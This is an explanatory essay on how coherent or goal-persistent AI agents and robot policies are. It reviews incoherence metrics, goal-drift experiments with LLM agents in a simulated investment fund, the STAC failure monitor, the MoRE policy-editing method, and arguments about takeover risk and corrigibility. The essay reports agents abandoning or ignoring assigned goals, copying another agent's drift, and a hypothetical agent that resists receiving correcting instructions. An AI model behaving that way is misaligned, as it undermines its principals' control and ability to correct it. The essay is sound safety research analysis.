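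Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. This measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is zero if every run makes the same mistake, and one if the mistakes cancel out on average.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would mind being disconnected. Each model attempted each task about 30 times. The analysis of the multiple-choice questions used versions of the formula suited to probabilities.

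On every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length and found that the variance share was much larger in the longer half, although accuracy was nearly the same in both halves.

Instructing a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance share, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If bias and variance contribute equally at first, averaging nine answers cuts the variance share from 50% to 10%. But averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

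The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller variance share on easy questions but a larger one on the hardest group, because bias fell faster than variance there. The same trend appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.

In another experiment, small networks with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable weights were trained to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Here too, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. But these networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from differences between starting points. Rerunning a network from the same point would have produced the same path every time.

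### Three agents and two exits

A simple case shows which sense of coherence this measure captures. Three agents each start between two exits, five steps from either, and should leave by the one on the right. We count the right exit as +1 and the left as −1. The first agent picks an exit at random and walks straight to it. The second steps left or right at random until it reaches an exit. The third always goes left.

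| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Variance share | Chance of guessing its exit after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random and keeps to its choice | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Dithers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Always goes left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two agents get the same score because the calculation uses only their outcomes. But the first takes five steps, and its destination is clear after one, while the second takes 25 steps on average and may still turn back when it is one step from an exit. The variance share measures how repeatable an agent's outcomes are across episodes, so a high share is no evidence that the agent switches goals within an episode.

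If an agent takes the correct exit with probability p, its squared bias is 4(1−p)² and its variance is 4p(1−p), so its variance share is p. That share is 0.99 for an agent that is right 99% of the time and 0.01 for one that is right 1% of the time.

The same formula applies to a software test that a model passes with probability p. Across all the tests for one repair, the variance share is the chance that the model would pass a test in another run after failing it in one. This chance is useful when deciding whether to try again, but it would be odd to call a model incoherent because a second attempt is likely to succeed.

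### Objections to the measure

Online critics similarly objected that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never fails counts as highly incoherent if its few errors vary, even if it competently pursues a harmful goal the rest of the time.

Hägele and colleagues say they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. They call their measure "incoherence" in an abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, but mostly "error incoherence" in the revised blog post about the work. The new name is more accurate, though it still doesn't make clear that the score ignores everything that happens before the outcome.

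More mistakes don't automatically mean a larger variance share. A test that a model fails in all 30 runs contributes only bias, however hard it is. Longer tasks could therefore have produced more repeatable errors, but they did not, so the result for longer reasoning was not trivial. Some critics had thought it was trivial because models make more random mistakes on harder tasks.

A better objection to comparing runs on the same question is that a short argument might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one might support any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, whatever model was answering it. The comparison can't rule this out because the models determined how long each run lasted.

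Lengthening the reasoning by giving models a larger budget usually lowered the variance share slightly. This suggests that long reasoning is more a sign of an unsettled answer than a cause of one. Reasoning length can still help with prediction, because a model that takes much longer than usual over a question is more likely to give a different answer on another run.

Critics also argued that the paper overstated the effect of model size, since variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Gemma 3 models on four of the five groups of questions. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent, which fits the results better.

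### Many runs and one run

Whether incoherence makes an agent harder to predict depends partly on whether we want to predict many runs or one. In 1,000 independent runs, both the agent that picks an exit at random and the one that dithers will almost certainly leave by the right-hand exit between 450 and 550 times, but nobody can predict the exit in a single run better than chance. The owner of a large fleet of such robots could plan for a roughly even split, but that wouldn't help someone standing in one robot's way. That plan could also fail if the runs weren't independent, for example if the same message made every robot change goals at once.

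Persistence matters once a run has begun. People predict one another largely by inferring a goal from past actions, and this works only if the goal lasts. Suppose there are two possible goals and an observer knows for certain which one an agent has now. If the agent changes to the other goal with probability h each second, the probability that it has the same goal k seconds later is

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + (1-2h)^k\big)$$

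If an agent has a 1% chance each second of switching between two goals, the chance that it has the same goal as at the start is 91% after ten seconds, 65% after a minute and about 50% after five minutes. Watching the agent longer beforehand would not help, because its actions from five minutes ago are almost no evidence of its present goal. A persistent agent, by contrast, becomes easier to predict the longer someone watches it.

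The formula assumes that switches happen at random. An observer who knows what triggers them can make better predictions, for example by noticing that a policy always heads for the cave when the cave comes into view. Such a policy is incoherent in the first sense but still quite predictable.

### Goals that drift

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing messages and using software tools, usually receive their goal in writing, and the obvious forecast is that they will keep pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this forecast with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The researchers then used news stories and emails to press the agent towards the other goal, without ever ordering it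 to change.

They compared the share of available money the agent put into suitable stocks under pressure with the share it invested when nobody pressed it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the *goal drift* score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. Scores were much lower when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal. Some of the drift may therefore have been a defensible reading of a vague instruction, since an investment manager might reasonably listen to the fund's clients.

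A second experiment is closer to unjustified switching. The agents had to pursue profit for a while so that they could reduce emissions later, then return to that original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest cases it failed to sell a few old ones.

To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated token. Most agents then drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless strings, the more of these strings there were, the worse agents performed afterwards. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, much like the copycat policies that repeat their last action,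 though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Under the original pressure, all of the models stuck to the goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. They then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and most of the other models varied a lot from run to run.

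In another test, the instructions changed after 15 steps, and an agent that had been seeking profit should then have begun to cut emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely, so these failures were easy to predict for anyone who knew the model.

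This kind of drift follows the pressure in the messages or the pattern in the record, so an observer who reads both can often foresee it. In some of these experiments, the agent's past actions predicted its next ones better than its written goal did. Asking the agent about its goal can help too. When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run what goal they were pursuing, those that had drifted further were more likely to name the wrong one.

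An incoherent agent's good behaviour in one test is a weaker guide to its behaviour in another than a coherent agent's would be. Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models that copied another agent's drift away from its goal. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, but resisted drift better in several of the other tests.

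### Conflicting plans as a warning

Inconsistency can also help an observer predict failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) proposes that a robot is more likely to fail if its planned actions keep changing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the resulting method, STAC, which applies to policies that execute only part of each action chunk, so that successive chunks overlap.

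At each decision, the program draws many chunks instead of one. It compares the range of actions that the policy planned for the overlapping steps with the range that it plans now, then adds up the differences over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

k is the number of steps between decisions, j is the number of comparisons so far, and D̂ measures the distance between the old and new action distributions. The program raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which Agia set so that 95% of a sample of successful runs stayed below it. This limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs in similar conditions, but doesn't guarantee that the program catches any particular share of failures.

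In a simulation in which two robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. When a real robot pushed a chair under a table, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Many of the simulated tests used objects of unfamiliar sizes, so the plans may have changed because the policy had not learned to handle those objects, not because it was switching between learned goals.

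STAC could even miss a policy that, at a fork, gives left and right equal probability at every decision. The robot may turn back and forth, but the distribution never changes, so the total stays at zero. If the policy instead commits to the left after its first step, its distribution shifts from an even split to entirely left, which adds to the total. Successful runs also contain such shifts, so the threshold should allow for a few of them. The measure that Lian and colleagues used would catch the dithering robot because it compares the chunks the policy actually sampled.

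STAC also misses many failures in which the robot steadily does the wrong thing. In simulated tests dominated by such failures, it detected only 44% of them. Agia added a vision-language model that assessed from video whether the robot was making progress, and together the two detected 93%. The second monitor was slower, but there is usually more time to intervene when a robot is steadily putting a cover in the wrong place than when it is moving erratically.

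## Whether incoherent agents are safer

A persistent agent is easier to predict than one that keeps changing goals, but it is also more likely to finish what it starts, including something harmful. Some researchers therefore see incoherence as a reason to worry less about advanced AI.

### The argument for safety

Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the survey on intelligence and coherence, starts from a familiar story about dangerous AI. A paperclip company tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine overthrows governments as a step towards making more. To do this, the machine must be *supercoherent* as well as intelligent, meaning that it behaves far more coherently than any person or institution. Applied to a policy that imitates people, the argument runs as follows:

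1. The gravest harms, such as taking control away from people, require an agent to pursue one aim over many steps.
2. An agent that imitates people with conflicting aims does not sustain one aim for that long.
3. Such an agent is therefore less able to cause the gravest harms.

Sohl-Dickstein observes that people have inconsistent, changing goals and often sabotage themselves, though the observation is not about imitation in particular. Incoherent machines would still do damage, but Sohl-Dickstein expects it to look more like industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover.

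In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) gives a reason to accept the first premise. Suppose an agent always does whatever best serves a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent has a reason to control anything that affects those outcomes, which could include every resource. But a machine can push towards an outcome without looking for new ways to achieve it. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot would tidy that house reliably but have no tendency to take over the neighbours' houses or improve itself. A memoryless cloned policy works in much the same way.

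Grace adds that an agent needs long-term goals to gain from seizing resources. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time raising money for better chess lessons. Grace presents these points as gaps in the case for AI risk that others may be able to fill.

Human levels of coherence are enough for very large harms, at least when many people act together. People have driven many simpler animals to extinction, even though the survey's raters judged people to be among the least coherent living creatures. This contradicts the claim that an agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently than its victim, which is how a critic in an online discussion restated the argument of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The essay itself claims only that one kind of catastrophe is less likely.

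Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that a more intelligent agent could achieve more despite being less coherent. An agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If the total rises tenfold while the fraction falls from 50% to 10%, effective capability doubles.

### How much persistence a project needs

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of keeping to its aim at each step. Its chance of doing so for n steps in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. If a harmful project takes 1,000 uninterrupted steps, this agent will almost certainly fail on any given attempt.

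But an agent that drops a project may return to it. Suppose the agent does other things for an average of 900 steps after each lapse, so it spends about a tenth of its time on the project. How long the project takes depends on whether the earlier progress is still there when the agent returns.

| Length of project | Chance of finishing without a lapse | Average time if progress is kept | Average time if each lapse destroys all progress |
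|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 37% | About 1,000 steps | About 1,700 steps |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | About 10,000 steps | About 23 million steps |

The first premise therefore holds for long projects that cannot survive an interruption. For example, an agent that is deceiving someone in conversation may have to start again if it switches to another goal halfway through. But an agent that has stolen passwords or put money in a bank account will still have them when it returns. People overseeing the agent can also undo its unfinished work while it is busy elsewhere. If they always do so, the project of 1,000 steps takes 23 million steps on average instead of 10,000.

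An agent's other aims may undo its progress. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. They cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. If an agent spends 55% of its steps building something and 45% tearing it down, it makes one step of net progress for every ten it takes, so a 100-step project takes about 1,000 steps.

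However, conflicting aims often share early steps. In Minecraft, a house, a boat and a mine all need wood. If an agent divides its time equally among ten aims, and half the work on each is raising money, it spends half its time raising money, even if it never keeps to one aim for long. An agent that copied many people's ambitions could accumulate money or access in this way, though it might still need persistence to do great harm with them.

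The second premise is true only of some imitators. A policy may have enough memory to infer one aim and keep to it, or its surroundings may show what to do next. Further training can also make a policy persistent, as reinforcement learning did for VPT.

### Harms that take seconds

Many harmful actions take so few steps that an incoherent agent is likely to finish them before it switches goals. An agent with a 99% chance of keeping its goal at each step completes a ten-step action about 90% of the time.

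*Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to hand someone a knife. Its demonstrators sometimes offered the handle and sometimes the blade. Both methods complete the handover, so a policy that copies the demonstrations will sometimes offer the blade. The handover takes a few seconds, and a robot that commits firmly to one method in each run is dangerous whenever it offers the blade.

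One remedy is to remove the dangerous demonstrations and train the policy again, but that requires the original data and a full training run. Wang and colleagues instead edit the trained policy with a method called MoRE, short for "mode redirection". They first train a classifier to recognise each mode from the policy's internal activity or predicted actions. They then train the policy a little further, for fewer than 500 steps, on a loss with two parts:

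$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{good}}}\big[L_{\text{BC}}(x)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{open}}}\Big[-\log \sum_{i \in S} q(i \mid x)\Big]$$

The first part is the policy's original cloning loss on examples of acceptable behaviour, which preserves its skill. In the second part, S is the set of acceptable modes, q(i | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to mode i, and γ sets the strength of the correction. This part pushes the policy from unacceptable modes towards acceptable ones. It applies only when the classifier gives the unacceptable mode a probability below one half, because the robot has probably not committed to that mode yet. A later push is more likely to spoil the movement than redirect it.

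The table gives success rates in percent for four simulated tasks. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in an acceptable way.

| Task | Original policy | After MoRE | Retrained on acceptable demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, two sides | 50.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Push-Wall, two sides | 37.0 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Push-Pillars, four routes | 21.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Four-legged robot, two routes | 50.0 | 84.3 | 100.0 |

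The average gain was 44 percentage points. The original scores are low partly because each mode was treated as the acceptable one in turn, so a policy with two modes that always finished the task would average exactly 50%, however it divided its runs. After the edit, the four-legged robot completed the task by either route 85% of the time, down from 100%. Both parts of the loss were necessary. Without the push towards acceptable modes, the robot succeeded 49% of the time, and without the part that preserves skill, only 27%.

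The method also worked when the examples came from the policy's own runs, though less well, with 88% success in Push-T. On a real robot arm, an edited version of π0.5 offered the knife's handle more often and completed about as many handovers as before.

Wang and colleagues caution that MoRE is not a certified safety layer. It needs examples labelled by mode, so it can't remove a harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed, and testing could easily miss a rare one. Suppose one demonstrator in 1,000 had a harmful aim, and a policy draws one demonstrator's aim at the start of each run and keeps it. The harmful aim has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 test runs, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the next 1,000 runs.

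Wavering can also cause accidents when no demonstrator had a harmful aim. A household robot that lights the stove and then abandons the soup for another chore leaves a fire hazard, even though both chores are harmless. Suppose a chore takes 20 steps and the robot has a 1% chance of abandoning it at each one. It will leave 18% of its chores unfinished, or about nine a day if it starts 50. If people clear up half of the unfinished chores each day, the number will level off at about 18. Most of these may be no worse than an unmade bed, but safety precautions are often the last step of a job, such as turning off the stove or locking the knives away. An agent that tends to stop early will skip them more often than other steps.

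### What users will pay for

Incoherence can protect people only while it lasts, and users have good reasons to want less of it, since a robot that leaves 18% of its chores unfinished is annoying as well as dangerous. If developers reduce the robot's chance of dropping a task at each step from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a lapse rises from 0.004% to 37%. This makes the robot better at both useful and harmful projects, unless developers also change which projects it undertakes.

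Grace sees incentives both for and against making systems goal-directed. A goal-directed system is valuable because its user can name an objective and leave the planning to the machine. But if a system pursues objectives so relentlessly that small errors in describing them lead to terrible results, users will want a less relentless one. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to settle on a moderate degree of goal-directedness, though probably more than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the user.

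This reply is stronger against relentless maximisation than against ordinary persistence. Customers may not want a robot that buys the neighbours' houses to keep them tidy, but they will want one that finishes the washing-up. An agent may need to keep to a task for only a few thousand steps to do serious harm, which is well short of what Sohl-Dickstein calls supercoherence.

Sohl-Dickstein accepts that incoherence might not keep rising with intelligence. Very intelligent machines might notice and correct their own inconsistencies, as people perhaps do when they form organisations with a mission. Sohl-Dickstein therefore suggests treating it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence start rising together. This would require the right measure of coherence. Hägele and colleagues measured how repeatable errors are, which doesn't show how long an agent keeps to a project.

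### Whether agents become coherent by themselves

Agents might also become more coherent without help from developers. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, and in doing so will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

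Inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. Someone who pays a penny each time to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea ends up with the same drink and three pence less. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score coffee above tea, juice above coffee and tea above juice. An agent that noticed the loss and could change its preferences would have a reason to do so. Many writers have used such *coherence arguments* to predict that advanced AI will act like a maximiser of expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

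The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. To see this, let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the next action:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent does } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a utility function gives an agent one point for each action it actually takes, no other behaviour could score higher. A robot that twitches on the floor and a Minecraft policy that keeps switching between the trees and the cave both count as perfect maximisers under such a function. Shah concludes that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behaviour.

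Grace accepts this as a matter of logic but gives two reasons why coherence arguments still matter. First, the arguments can make some behaviour more likely even if they rule none out. Second, an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour, since coherence also depends on what happens inside the agent.

For example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $1 more than at the start and still can't take morning classes. The program may have preferred exactly this series of purchases, but if it was trying to get the user a good membership and save money, and weighed these aims differently at each step, it has a reason to change. Grace also compares two couples in parked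 cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car moves, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

Grace describes three ways an agent could come under pressure to be more coherent: it could reform itself, its makers or the training process could favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents could outcompete others. An agent that reforms itself will probably want much the same things as before but waste less effort. It is unlikely to adopt an arbitrary goal, such as performing an elaborate series of twitches. Grace therefore expects that greater coherence will usually make behaviour more goal-directed.

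We don't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent. An agent can also try to make its preferences coherent and fail. In one of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It tries to fix this by valuing oranges the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

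A memoryless cloned policy is unlikely to make itself more coherent, because it cannot detect that it has gone in a circle and its weights do not change while it acts. Nothing would push Grace's tidying robot toward coherence either, unless some of its rules happened to make it change itself. People write lists and resolutions to stick to their aims, so a policy that copies people's writing could become more coherent by writing such a list and reading it back later. But for most cloned policies, the likelier source of coherence is further training that rewards success.

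### Whether there are coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the mathematics behind Omohundro's prediction. Many writers on AI safety had claimed that certain theorems prove an agent is liable to choose *dominated strategies* unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none proves that claim.

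The best known of these results, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they do not constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes two of those four axioms.

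Thornley concentrates on one of these axioms, *completeness*, which requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with one cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. The young man in Sartre's story seems to have had such a gap.

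An agent with a preferential gap can be exploited if it accepts any trade in which it doesn't prefer what it gives up. It may trade the egg for the album, then the album for the same egg with a scratch, and end up with a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after trading away the perfect egg, it keeps the album. Under certain assumptions, including that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, Thornley shows that this rule protects it from all such exploitation without ever requiring it to act against its preferences.

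This rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A memoryless policy that accepted or refused each trade at random would end up with the scratched egg one time in four. Thornley's agent avoids the loss through a kind of commitment, because its earlier choice limits its later ones. Bratman's planners do something similar when they refuse to reopen a decision.

Some readers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* preferred a looser definition by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, on which such a theorem proves that an agent that avoids harming itself in some specified way has some specified kind of coherence. Many theorems fit that definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the specified coherence is the kind that would make an AI dangerous. Another commenter thought that Thornley needed a stronger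 case against completeness and against other ways of making coherence arguments. That would be a fair demand of anyone who claims that advanced agents will have incomplete preferences, but Thornley claims only that the existing arguments give us little reason to expect complete ones.

Even if Thornley is right, an agent with incomplete preferences is not necessarily safe. An agent with a preferential gap between two harmful projects could pick one at random and complete it while following Thornley's rule. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences may only twitch. So we can't use these theorems to predict whether an agent will stick with a project for 1,000 steps or whether the project will be harmful.

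### Three agents compared

Persistence is only one of the things that affect safety, as a comparison of three agents shows. Suppose that one demonstrator in 1,000 had a harmful aim. The first agent draws a new aim from its demonstrators every minute. The second draws one at the start of each hour and keeps it for that hour. The third keeps to a goal that someone gives it.

| | Wavers | Keeps a randomly drawn human aim | Keeps a goal it is given |
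|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that takes a minute | Occurs in about 6% of hours | Occurs in 0.1% of hours, up to 60 times in each | Depends on the goal and its side effects |
| Harm that takes an unbroken hour | Almost never occurs | Occurs in 0.1% of hours | Depends on the goal and its side effects |
| Correction | May not last beyond the next draw | Requires people to stop or retrain the agent | Requires a new goal, if the agent still responds to one |
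| Oversight | Past behaviour reveals little about the next aim | The first few minutes often reveal the aim | People can compare its behaviour with its goal |

The wavering agent is much safer when a harmful act takes an hour. When it takes a minute and nobody intervenes, the two agents that draw their aims at random each cause an average of 0.06 harmful acts an hour, because they spend the same share of their time on harmful aims. But the persistent agent's harmful acts come one after another. If an overseer stops each agent for the rest of the hour after its first harmful act, the persistent agent causes an average of 0.001 harmful acts an hour, while the wavering agent causes almost 60 times as many. Persistence can therefore make an agent safer if its harms are small and people are watching. Stopping the agent doesn't help much if the first harmful act is already a disaster.

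Grace offers some reassurance about the second agent. People's values differ, so an AI system with values somewhere in the human range might be no worse, on average, than some other person in its position. Society also restrains people with bad intentions, mostly by making it unprofitable to act on them. But Grace suspects that such incentives would restrain more capable agents less. A copied aim may also have been harmless in the original person only because that person's abilities were limited. For example, someone who wants to win every argument on a forum has to sleep, but a program with the same aim could post all night from a thousand accounts.

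The third agent has no harmful aims of its own, but it will carry out whatever goal it receives. Sohl-Dickstein's list of other ways AI could lead to catastrophe includes a powerful state asking a well-aligned superintelligent machine to make everyone in the world compliant forever. The machine does exactly what its user wants, and its persistence makes the request far more dangerous. A wavering machine might fail to carry out the request, but a persistent machine that could not accept such a goal would not carry it out either.

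How the third agent represents its goal also affects whether people can correct it. If its goal is simply that a house should exist, a new instruction to explore a cave threatens that goal, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to avoid receiving the instruction. It would not have this reason if it had a relativised commitment, of the kind Rao and Georgeff discuss, to build only for as long as its user wants a house. An agent with this commitment could still be as persistent as the first builder through rain, distractions and long trips to fetch sand.

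The user must still be the right person to make that decision. Suppose two household robots are equally persistent. One accepts only a fixed list of chores, and any adult in the house can cancel them. The other accepts any instruction from anyone within earshot and lets only that person cancel it. A burglar could ask the second robot to open the door, and the owners could not cancel the instruction.
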